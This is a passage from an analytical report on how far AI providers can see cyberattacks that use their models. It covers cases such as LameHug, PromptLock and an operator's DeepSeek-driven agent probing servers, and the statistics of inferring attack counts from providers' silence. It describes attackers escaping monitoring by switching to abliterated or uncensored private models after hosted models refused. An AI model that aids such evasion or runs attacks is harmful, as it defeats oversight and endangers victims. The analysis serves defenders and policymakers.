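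Providers may still see many attacks after open-weight models become able to support them, since many attackers still get what they want from hosted models. As long as hosted models stay ahead, there will also be a period after each new ability appears when only hosted models have it. In late 2026, providers could still expect to receive the requests behind any AI attack that needed a model as good as GPT-6 Astra. They could no longer expect this for attacks within reach of GLM-5.3, and no later decision by Zhipu can change that.

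## Attacks traced to open-weight models, and the dispute over how few there are

Tests of GLM-5.3 show what attackers could do with a private model. To find out whether attackers are doing it, investigators have to trace real attacks back to the model used, which they have rarely managed with open-weight models. Some people conclude that attacks using these models are still uncommon, and others that most of them go unnoticed.

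### How investigators identify a model

Investigators have the best chance of tracing an attack to a model when the malware uses the model while it runs. Such a program needs the address of the service and the text of its prompts, and usually a model name and an API key. SentinelOne's researchers searched collections of malware for keys and prompts. OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* reports that they found a new program, MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4. Keys are especially useful because the provider can look up the account they belong to.

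But many harmless programs contain keys too. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files, and found 647 different keys for AI services. About two thirds of the files with keys were Android apps, whose developers often leave keys in the code by mistake.

Traffic from an infected computer to an AI company is another clue, though it can mislead. The internet security company Akamai found malware that used the same kind of web address as a chat model but sent none of the fields of a real request. The attacker apparently used the address as camouflage.

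Sometimes investigators can tell that an attacker used AI but not which model. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an extortion attack that Sysdig attributed to an AI agent. The attack code had plain-language comments about what it was meant to do, and the attacker diagnosed and corrected failures extremely fast. Both are good signs of AI, but many models write such comments and work at that speed.

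Recovered logs like those in the OALABS Research case are the best evidence, because they can name the model and record the prompts.

A finished exploit or phishing email normally carries no such mark. It consists of ordinary code or text, and the attacker can delete any comments that look machine-written. If the attacker used a private model, investigators also have no account to look up. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, advanced Linux malware that a developer built with AI, as indistinguishable from the work of a professional team.

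This makes large counts of AI-made malware hard to use. In the year to February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files that matched its rules for spotting AI, some with traces of DeepSeek. The total suggests that AI-assisted malware is common, but it counts files rather than attacks and leaves out malware whose developers cleaned up the code.

### LameHug and PromptLock

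The clearest early case of an attack with an open-weight model is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered in mid-2025. According to SnailSploit's *Weaponized AI Supply Chain*, the Russian hacking group APT28 used it against Ukrainian government agencies. The malware sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, and ran the Windows commands the model returned, rather than carrying a fixed list of commands. These commands collected information about the computer and helped steal files.

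Alibaba had published the model's weights, but LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face, but not Alibaba, could have seen the requests. Identifying who sent them would have been harder. Fishbein notes that a free Hugging Face account requires no payment method and that attackers can easily replace its access tokens. The victim's network could also have recorded connections to Hugging Face, which few government offices have reason to contact.

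PromptLock would have been much harder for an AI company to see. This ransomware runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama on the infected computer itself, so its requests to the model never leave the machine. The model writes scripts that list files, copy them out and encrypt them. The method only works if the victim's computer is powerful enough to run the model. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes a test on a virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores, and warns that this is not a standard computer.

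But researchers at New York University had built PromptLock as a prototype. Fishbein says so, yet still includes it in a table of five malware families headed "Cases Found in the Wild". Only the entries for PromptLock and LameHug list an open-weight model, so counting PromptLock as a real attack doubles the total for such models from one to two.

### Cases from 2026

Unit 42 published the most detailed new case in July. A Chinese-speaking operator who used the names knaithe and KnYuan sent instructions over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands. The model was DeepSeek. In a recorded session on May 7, the agent downloaded public attack code for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 possible targets with a search engine for internet-connected systems. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.

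The agent then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks. It found 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the forms it found required a login. It scanned more than 50 others but had found no way in when the record ended.

The operator had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and running commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. Unit 42 believes the agent only narrowly failed, since a target with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is plausible, but the confirmed damage came from methods that the operator could have used without an agent.

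DeepSeek's weights are public, but the operator used the company's own service, so DeepSeek received every request the agent made. The operator also tested Claude Code and may have used Codex, both through an intermediary. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar step by DeepSeek. The case became public because the agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the operator's keys, scripts and logs to the internet.

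The BOSSAI campaign is better evidence of private use, because its operator turned to abliterated models on their own machines and real organizations lost data. In other attacks, there is evidence that AI was used, but the model has not been identified. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack from late 2026 in which a person carried out some stages and an AI agent carried out others.

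| Case | Model | Who could have seen the requests | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face | Use against Ukrainian government agencies |
| The operator knaithe | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | None by the agent; data theft by hand |
| BOSSAI | Hosted models, then abliterated ones | Providers, until the switch | Theft of personal and medical data |
| Attack on small Telegram apps | A model that resisted, then an uncensored one | The first model's provider, then whoever ran the second | Copy of a database with more than 1,300 users |
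| JadePuffer | Not identified | Depends on the model | Encryption of a company's database |

Of these cases, only BOSSAI clearly involved models that no AI company could monitor, so counting every attack that used DeepSeek or Qwen as hidden would overstate the problem. But hidden attacks are also the least likely to be recorded in such a table.

### Saxe's warning

About a week after GLM-5.2's release in mid-June 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use of AI models would soon transform cybercrime. Saxe argues that even if attackers could open fake accounts and get around refusals, the provider logged what they did and would learn their methods, goals and targets if it caught them later. Saxe thinks this risk had kept many attackers from making full use of AI agents.

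He thought GLM-5.2 removed that risk because an attacker could train away its refusals and run it on eight H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected a "dark economy" to grow around such models, in which some criminals would run them and sell access to others, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Attackers could then manage teams of agents through a whole break-in, or run long romance scams with little human effort. He thought criminals would probably have their equivalent of the Claude Code boom before the end of 2026.

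Saxe slightly overrated GLM-5.2 by putting it on par with leading American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies give it the same rating, but for investigating incidents and finding flaws. The British and American government institutes put it about four months behind on attacks. That gap doesn't weaken his argument much, because models four months old were already good enough for many break-ins.

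His premise about logging is more doubtful, since the hackers whose files OALABS Research and Cisco Talos studied mostly used hosted models anyway. But some forum members worry about being logged, and logging probably deters careful attackers much more than careless ones.

Part of the market that Saxe predicted has appeared. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, links to two companies that publicly offer abliterated models through an API. Their customers don't need their own hardware, but they have to send their prompts to a company, so they lose the secrecy that Saxe considers the main advantage.

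### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a much calmer view. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He argued that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling digital infrastructure, and that this prediction was likely to be wrong. He also wrote that even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

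Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's further point that public information shows closed models behind most documented attacks. Lambert also admitted in his post that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. Blanco also objects that an attack can happen without anybody attributing it to a particular model.

A month without reported attacks is weak evidence about ordinary crime, because investigators take longer than that to report a case. Unit 42 published about two months after the session it described. The hacker in the OALABS Research case obtained his copy of Claude Code in mid-February, and the researchers reported on him in June. At that pace, an attack with GLM-5.3 in the middle of September would become public between mid-November and mid-January. Attackers also needed time to set up the model.

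The delay matters much less for a disaster. If criminals had shut down hospitals or payment systems across a country in September, everyone would have known within hours, even if nobody could name the model. Lambert's observation is therefore evidence against the idea that publishing such a model leads to catastrophe almost at once, but we can learn hardly anything from it about whether gangs were using GLM-5.3 to break into more companies than before.

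His point about closed models is weaker. Many of the documented cases come from providers' reports or the files of hosted programming tools, so closed models would probably account for most of the public record even if private models were used in half of all AI-assisted attacks.

Uren had taken a position between the two in June. He thought attackers could not yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that such models already made experts faster. The knaithe case fits this description well, because the agent failed on its own and its operator broke into several systems by hand.

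### Black October

A series of security emergencies that practitioners named "Black October" began less than two weeks after Lambert's post. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by Hacktron, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, lists five that became public between October 16 and 23. They involved the programming language PHP, the compression software Brotli, the media server Plex, the code-hosting program GitLab and eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites.

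The PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm because about 70% of websites use the language. In some setups, an attacker could take control of a server without a password by sending it specially built requests. Defenders found the flaws. The PHP Foundation asked the security company Calif to audit the language, and Calif started on July 30 with OpenAI's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Ryan Austin of Calif identified an exploitable flaw on August 11, and OpenAI's researchers did the same later that day. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, made its discovery separately, also with AI.

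AI clearly mattered here, though it didn't work alone. The PHP Foundation had known about the problem since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a Wiz researcher told WIRED no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". But in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card says that a human decided where to look, guided by a similar bug from 2004. Austin also cautioned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts.

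AI played a smaller part, or none, in some of the other incidents. eMudhra's problem was a mistake in generating secret keys, which should be enormous random numbers. One of the keys was the number 4, and the other seven were about as easy to guess, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The GitLab flaws came from a researcher with access to a leading hosted model, according to Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, though access doesn't show how much the model contributed. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, also counts a break-in at LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many AI models.

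Defenders were also behind the wider surge in disclosures. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, up from nearly 1,000 in September and roughly 100 in a normal month before that, and credited AI-driven bug hunting for the increase. Attackers were already exploiting only one of those flaws. By then Microsoft had disclosed over 4,000 flaws in 2026, while the US government had added only 26 flaws in Microsoft products to its list of those known to be under attack. A rise in disclosures is therefore a poor measure of harm. It may even mean software is getting safer, provided people install the updates.

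### How much damage the flaws caused

Attackers began trying to use PHP2Shell before it was announced on October 21. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes the head of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the web. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by that night. Amazon had recorded an attempt on October 17, when the details were supposed to be secret, and could not tell how the attacker had got them.

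Far fewer attempts succeeded. In the most serious confirmed campaign, the attacker took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. Two belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, the company that discovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Attackers also used the Plex flaws to install programs that mine cryptocurrency. A fix had been available since early August, but many owners had not installed it.

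More break-ins may come to light. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, security consultant Jamieson O'Reilly says confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later. About three weeks after the fix, Card had still seen no sign of mass exploitation, though he added that nobody can see the whole internet.

Hacktron tested one possible explanation for the low number. It gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. The exploit has to be adapted because memory is arranged differently on each system. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work on a local copy but not on the target after 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not complete the first step.

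Hacktron hypothesizes that attackers mostly have open-weight models, which weren't good enough, while the hosted models capable of the attack are restricted and monitored. Hacktron reports only one attempt per model on one target, which is too little to confirm or rule out the hypothesis. A skilled attacker could also have helped GLM-5.3 past the point where it got stuck, and somebody did break into those 24 firewalls. Hacktron also offers a simpler explanation, which is that breaking into a server doesn't make money by itself, and stolen source code or customer data can be hard to sell.

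If Hacktron is right about the models, the absence of mass attacks through PHP2Shell is weak evidence of how many criminals use open-weight models, because criminals could be using them every day against easier targets. The restrictions on hosted models would also be helping, but only until open-weight models catch up.

### Lambert's second thoughts

On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new period of instability without exaggerating. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

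In October, Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and hospitals and public agencies elsewhere in Europe shut down their websites because they feared an attack. The public lost these services even though attackers hadn't broken in or disabled any of them. A count of successful attacks leaves out this kind of harm.

Black October is nevertheless poor evidence against Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3. Researchers with hosted models found the PHP flaws, and nobody has tied the attacks that followed to an open-weight model. Black October bears much more on his claim that a leak of Mythos in April would have been manageable. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found flaws in the same part of PHP within months, Wiz with different tools. Attackers with a similar model and similar skill would have had a reasonable chance of finding them too, and they wouldn't have told the PHP Foundation.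 Websites would have had neither a fix nor a warning. Lambert could reply that defenders had access to the same models and would have been searching too, as they were in August.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

Some of the warnings that Lambert set out to test are easier to disprove than others. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. That is a firm prediction, although he didn't say how soon the disaster would come or how large it would be. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", and a month with few attacks wouldn't refute that. Lambert knows that his critics deny having predicted a true disaster, but he answers that the public and the government heard them that way. That is a complaint about how people communicate risk, and attack statistics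 can't resolve it.

His own claim that little has changed becomes almost as hard to refute as the warnings if each large attack can be dismissed because the industry has bad habits or because nobody has traced the attack to AI. While he was writing on October 30, news came that hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He set this aside because the industry has always suffered large thefts, which is reasonable, especially as nobody had shown that AI was involved.

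Saxe was more specific than either, because he named a mechanism and expected results within the year. Providers' records can't confirm the mechanism, because private use leaves no trace in them, but the results are easier to check. Criminals who sell access to private models have to advertise for customers, and teams of agents that break into companies leave traces on the victims' networks whichever model runs them. If investigators keep recovering attackers' files through 2027 and still find that even skilled, careful operators mostly use hosted models, Saxe will have been wrong about how much secrecy matters to them.

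## What silence in one provider's records can show

The lack of attacks traced to private models is hard to interpret, and so is a provider's failure to find a certain kind of attack in its records. What the provider can conclude depends on its coverage (the share of malicious operations that use its service) and its detection rate (the share of those operations that it recognizes).

### From zero detections to an upper limit

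If attackers carry out N operations of some kind in a year, such as break-ins in which an AI agent works without human help, an average of N × s will involve the provider, where s is its coverage. The provider will recognize an average of N × s × d operations, where d is its detection rate. With 100 operations, coverage of 0.3 and a detection rate of 0.5, the provider should expect 15 detections.

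Each operation has a probability sd of being detected. If the operations are independent, the probability that all N escape detection is (1 − sd)^N. When sd is small, this is close to e^(−Nsd), where Nsd is the expected number of detections. A provider that should expect one detection will therefore find none about 37% of the time, and a provider that should expect three will find none about 5% of the time.

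A provider that finds nothing can therefore set Nsd equal to 3 and solve for N, which gives a 95% upper limit of 3/(sd). If there were more operations than that, the provider would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. Doctors use the same reasoning for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of n patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, so a surgeon who has seen no complications in 100 patients can't rule out a risk of 3%.

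The values of s and d in these examples are illustrative. If 30% of operations involve the provider and it recognizes half of those, finding none puts the upper limit at 20 operations in total (18 by the exact formula). If only 2% involve it, the limit is 300, though the provider's records would look the same in both cases.

The detection rate also depends on how long the provider has had to look, because providers often recognize an operation months later. Suppose a provider with 30% coverage recognizes 10% of the operations on its service within a month and 50% within a year. If it has found nothing in October's records by the end of November, the limit for October is 100 operations. If it has still found nothing a year later, the limit is 20.

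Independence is a strong assumption. If five groups each carry out ten operations, and each group reuses its own accounts and jailbreak, the provider will probably notice all of a group's operations or none of them. If it has a 15% chance of noticing each group, it will miss all five 44% of the time. If it had the same chance of noticing each of 50 independent operations, it would miss them all less than 0.1% of the time. It is therefore safer to treat N as the number of separate actors, which is usually much smaller than the number of attacks.

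People can also mistake the upper limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that 95% limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a provider looks for ten kinds of attack, finds none and calculates a limit of 300 for each. If coverage and detection are the same for every kind, the limit for all ten together is also 300, not the 3,000 reached by adding the separate limits. The paper recommends stating prior beliefs openly and calculating from them.

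### Comparing two possibilities

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh a provider's silence as evidence of whether there were 5 operations or 50. It takes the odds of 5 rather than 50 before the silence is considered and multiplies them by how many times more likely silence is with 5 operations than with 50.

With 30% coverage and 50% detection, the provider has a 47% chance of finding nothing if there were 5 operations, and about one chance in 1,800 if there were 50. Silence is therefore about 850 times as likely with 5 operations as with 50 (about 1,500 times by the exact formula), which is overwhelming evidence for the lower number. With 2% coverage and the same detection rate, the chances are 95% and 61%, so silence is only about 1.6 times as likely with 5 operations as with 50.

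Someone might start out thinking that 50 operations are ten times as likely as 5. After silence in the provider's records, they would think 5 about 85 times as likely as 50 if the provider's coverage were 30%. If coverage were only 2%, they would still think 50 about six times as likely as 5.

| Coverage | Detection rate | 95% upper limit on operations | How strongly silence favors 5 operations over 50 |
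|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20 | 850 to 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 60 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 30% | 10% | 100 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 2% | 50% | 300 | 1.6 to 1 |

In practice, a provider won't know which row applies to it. Suppose it considers coverage of 30% and of 2% equally likely, with 50% detection in both cases. Its average chance of finding nothing is then 71% if there are 5 operations and 30% if there are 50. Finding nothing is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely with 5 operations as with 50, and the upper limit is about 230. With 50 operations, the provider could realistically find none only if coverage were low. A reasonable suspicion of low coverage therefore weakens the evidence from silence almost as much as knowing that coverage is low.

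A better classifier would not help such a provider much. If coverage is 2%, even perfect detection only lowers the limit from 300 to 150. Evidence about coverage would help more, but it has to come from outside the company.

### Why trends mislead

A company can infer a trend in offensive cyber use from its yearly counts only if its coverage multiplied by its detection rate stays the same, and there is little reason to expect that with AI models.

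Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations in one year, use a provider's models in half of them, and the provider recognizes 40% of those. It detects 20. The next year there are 200 operations, but some attackers have switched to open-weight models, and only 20% of operations use the provider's models. With the same detection rate, the provider detects 16. Its annual report would show a 20% decline in a year when attacks doubled. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance, so a drop from 20 to 16 would be weak evidence of fewer attacks even if the share of operations using the provider's models had stayed the same.

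Better detection can also raise the count even if attacks don't increase, and may partly explain the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found among Anthropic's banned accounts.

Safeguards can lower coverage by sending people elsewhere, as they did with the BOSSAI operator and Hugging Face's investigators. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, reports that the investigators used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and, after commercial models refused, finished the job with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The commercial models' providers could have mistaken the investigators for an attacker whom the safeguards had stopped, when they were legitimate users who had continued their work with another model.

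*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting models displaces their use, and that governments could keep more of that use open to audit by subsidizing access to monitored cloud services. This would probably work for universities and companies that mainly need cheap computing, but the paper acknowledges that people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. The subsidies would therefore raise monitored services' share of all AI use much more than their share of attacks.

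A provider can correct for part of this by staging the same set of attacks on its own service every year. If it catches 40% of them one year and 80% the next, a doubled count of real attacks may just reflect better detection.

### Estimating how many actors nobody caught

*Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) describes capture-recapture as using the overlap between independent lists to estimate the size of a hidden population. The method came from wildlife research, where biologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

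Suppose one AI provider flags 80 malicious actors, another flags 50, and 10 actors appear on both lists. The first provider caught 10 of the 50 on the other list, or 20%. If those 50 are a fair sample of all malicious actors, the first provider caught about 20% of the total, so its 80 actors imply a total of about 400. The general formula is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap. The two lists contain 120 different actors, which leaves an estimated 280 that neither provider flagged.

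This method can't reliably fill the gap in providers' records because its assumptions fail here. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists three of them: the population doesn't change during the study, researchers can match individuals between lists, and everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The lists must also be independent, so being caught by one provider must not change an actor's chance of appearing on the other's list.

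Matching actors across the lists is hard because attackers use false names and stolen keys. If 15 actors were on both lists but analysts had recognized only 10 of them, the correct estimate would be 267 instead of 400. The population also changes as people take up hacking, give it up or get arrested.

Actors who use only private models are a more serious problem, because neither provider can catch them. If there were another 1,000 of them, the providers would still have lists of 80 and 50 with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 400. Link (2004) points out in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* that if some animals can never be caught, an analyst can at best estimate the number that can. More years of data would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the full total.

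The actors missing from the lists probably aren't typical. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes so much hardware and expertise that misuse of them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If so, the lists omit some of the actors defenders most need to know about.

Link also proved that even if everyone can be caught, the same data may fit very different totals, depending on how the chance of being caught varies between individuals. In one of his examples, two reasonable assumptions about this variation predict almost identical data. After catching 100 different animals, an analyst would conclude from one assumption that 83 others were never caught, and from the other that 156 were. Only an enormous sample could show which assumption was right.

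The two providers' detections aren't independent either. If each provider has a 50% chance of catching each of 100 careless actors and a 1% chance of catching each of 900 careful ones, each will catch about 59 actors, with about 25 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 140 actors, when there are 1,000. Nearly all the actors on both lists are careless ones, and their number makes it look as if the providers have caught most of the actors.

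The error can also go the other way. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, a 2020 paper, notes that being on one list may prevent being on another. If 100 attackers use only Claude and 100 others use only ChatGPT, the lists won't overlap, and the formula will divide by zero. Companies that tip each other off also create overlap, because one detection leads to the next. Any estimate would have to use what each company knew before they shared information.

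In the example with lists of 80 and 50, the correct total would be 960 if catching an actor at one provider tripled the odds of catching them at the other, and about 213 if it cut those odds to a third. The lists are compatible with both totals.

Lists from more providers would help only partly. With three lists, analysts can measure how two of them depend on each other among the actors on the third. They have to assume that the same dependence holds among actors who aren't on the third list, including everybody who uses only private models. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that every such estimate rests on an assumption that the data can't test, and that researchers who can't justify one should not produce an estimate. By that standard, nobody should use providers' lists to estimate the number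 of attackers in the world. Two lists could still establish a minimum number of actors, such as 120, if analysts have matched the lists correctly.

### When silence is informative

A provider can draw much firmer conclusions about its own service than about the world, because its coverage of operations there is 100% by definition. If it recognizes half of those operations and finds none, the upper limit on their number is six. Anthropic could therefore have good grounds to say that hardly anyone uses Claude for a certain kind of attack, but it could conclude much less from the same records about how many people carry out such attacks.

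Even this depends on a realistic detection rate. A company that catches nine out of ten staged attacks may catch a smaller share of real ones, because real attackers can keep trying new methods until one works, while its testers mostly use methods the company already knows.

Before any open-weight model has a particular ability, finding no misuse of it in providers' records can also be evidence about whether attackers are using it anywhere. If three companies host the only models with that ability and attackers divide evenly among them, each company can observe about a third of the operations, and together they can observe nearly all of them. The main exceptions would be operations by a government with its own secret model or by someone who had stolen a model's weights. All three companies would have to check the same period, since one company's records leave about two thirds of the operations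 unobserved.

Silence can also be informative when an actor's habits are known. Suppose recovered files show that a group carries out ten operations a month and uses Claude for 90% of them. If Anthropic usually recognizes half of those, it should expect to detect four or five a month, and would have only about a 1% chance of detecting none if the group's habits hadn't changed. A silent month would therefore be strong evidence of a change, but it wouldn't show whether the group had disbanded, moved to a private model or begun using stolen keys, as affiliates of ShinyHunters did.

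Silence is better evidence against widespread misuse than against a few cases. If a provider's records cover 2% of operations and it detects half of those, it should expect 30 detections when 3,000 separate actors each carry out one operation. If it finds none, there are almost certainly far fewer operations. A single detection is much more ambiguous. It suggests about 100 operations, but is reasonably consistent with anything from 3 to 560.

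### Whether providers will keep seeing attacks

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a Substack essay, argues that defenders could lose much of their view of AI-assisted attacks within a few years. It lists six sources of information: tests of models' hacking skills, defenders' own use of AI to find flaws, open-source attack tools, criminal forums, investigations of attacks, and providers' logs. It describes the logs as the clearest and most detailed of these, as long as attackers keep using hosted models.

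According to the essay, attackers will probably leave hosted models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models become too strict to work with, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Open-weight models could become as cost-effective even if they are less capable, because an attacker can run a weaker model for longer or build better software around it.

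There is already evidence for each condition. DeepSeek V4-Pro attacked the UK institute's simulated network for a small fraction of the price of Opus 4.5, hosted models refused the BOSSAI operator's requests, and attackers still mostly exploit known flaws that victims haven't fixed. Yet most of the hackers whose files investigators have recovered were using hosted models. Even allowing for the bias in those files, this suggests that not all attackers leave hosted models as soon as they could. Many probably keep using a tool until it stops working. The essay is convincing about the direction of the change but gives little basis for predicting its speed.

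Other sources of evidence could weaken at the same time. Criminals may move their discussions to private channels, and models may get better at hiding their involvement or imitating a human's working speed. According to the essay, the prospects for measuring what models can do are better, although tests quickly become too easy for the best ones. Defenders could therefore have a fairly good idea of what attackers can do with AI but know very little about how they actually use it.

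These weaknesses overlap because someone who runs a private model and never posts about it is missing from both provider records and forums. Silence in both places is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, and multiplying the odds from each would overstate their combined weight.

### Pooling providers' records

The essay proposes that governments set up an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" to combine warning signs from AI companies, cloud platforms and others that run infrastructure for AI agents. The exchange would help most against attackers who use several hosted models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to exploit weak and stolen passwords. Experts who advised GAO called insufficient data sharing a key challenge.

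If 60% of operations used at least one of the pooled providers, and those providers would recognize half of the operations that did, finding none would give an upper limit of 10 operations. If most attackers had moved to private models and only 5% of operations used the pooled providers, which still recognized half, the limit would be 120.

Some AI providers already share limited information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum, an industry body, defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, which doesn't clearly cover using a model to hack a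 hospital. Members may still share such cases as examples of dangerous capabilities. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the group.

The companies also cooperate when they are the victims. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced in April 2026 that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to steal their technology. This shows that competitors can pool evidence, at least when each stands to gain.

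The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, prefers strengthening such channels to creating new institutions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asks Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and recommends that companies concentrate on meaningful, actionable information instead of volume. That focus makes sense for stopping attacks, but it would be a mistake for estimating how common they are, because the estimate needs routine cases too. A pool of only the most striking cases would have the same bias as the companies' published reports.

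Privacy is the strongest objection to pooling. If a company has 100 million accounts and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will put 10,000 innocent people on a shared list. Some will be security professionals whose work looks like an attack, as Hugging Face's did. Replacing network addresses with scrambled codes protects people less than it seems to, because the older type of address has only about 4 billion possible values and a computer can try them all.

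The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share threat information, is also in doubt. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law had lapsed twice within a year, and that Senator Rand Paul was holding up a long-term renewal over concerns about free speech. The law now runs until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate the bill by early November.

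Companies may not trust the government with the information either. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center, where government and industry would share intelligence. It also describes how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable for more than two weeks in June 2026, which the company disputed. A provider that fears a similar order has a reason not to volunteer evidence that criminals are misusing its models.

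A modest version would avoid many of these problems. Each company could publish the number of accounts it bans for hacking each month and the share of staged attacks it caught. These figures would contain no prompts or names, and outsiders could use them to separate real changes on a service from changes in detection. They couldn't show how many people appear in more than one company's totals, because that would require matching individuals.

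### Reports from hosting companies

Pooling AI developers' records adds no information about how people use models they have downloaded. Companies that host open-weight models for customers could fill part of this gap. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for protecting AI systems from sabotage, recommends an information-sharing center that includes data center operators as well as AI developers. The center is meant to protect AI development, but it could also collect hosts' reports of attackers among their customers.

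Reports are useful only if the hosts look for misuse. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the hosts interrupted the work. If 20% of operations use a host but it recognizes none of them, its product sd is zero, and its report of no misuse is no evidence that misuse didn't occur. Staged attacks with published results would show which hosts' reports of no misuse are informative.

Screening every request takes computing power and staff, which raises costs for small hosts that compete mainly on price. Many customers also choose open-weight models to keep their prompts private. If every shared service began screening prompts, careful attackers could rent whole machines instead, and customers who want privacy, such as hospitals and law firms, might do the same.

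Platforms that distribute models could report with less effort. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of them. Hugging Face could easily monitor so few accounts and publish download counts for their models. But downloads measure availability rather than use, since one person who downloads a model can share it with hundreds of others or never use it.

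### Reports from victims

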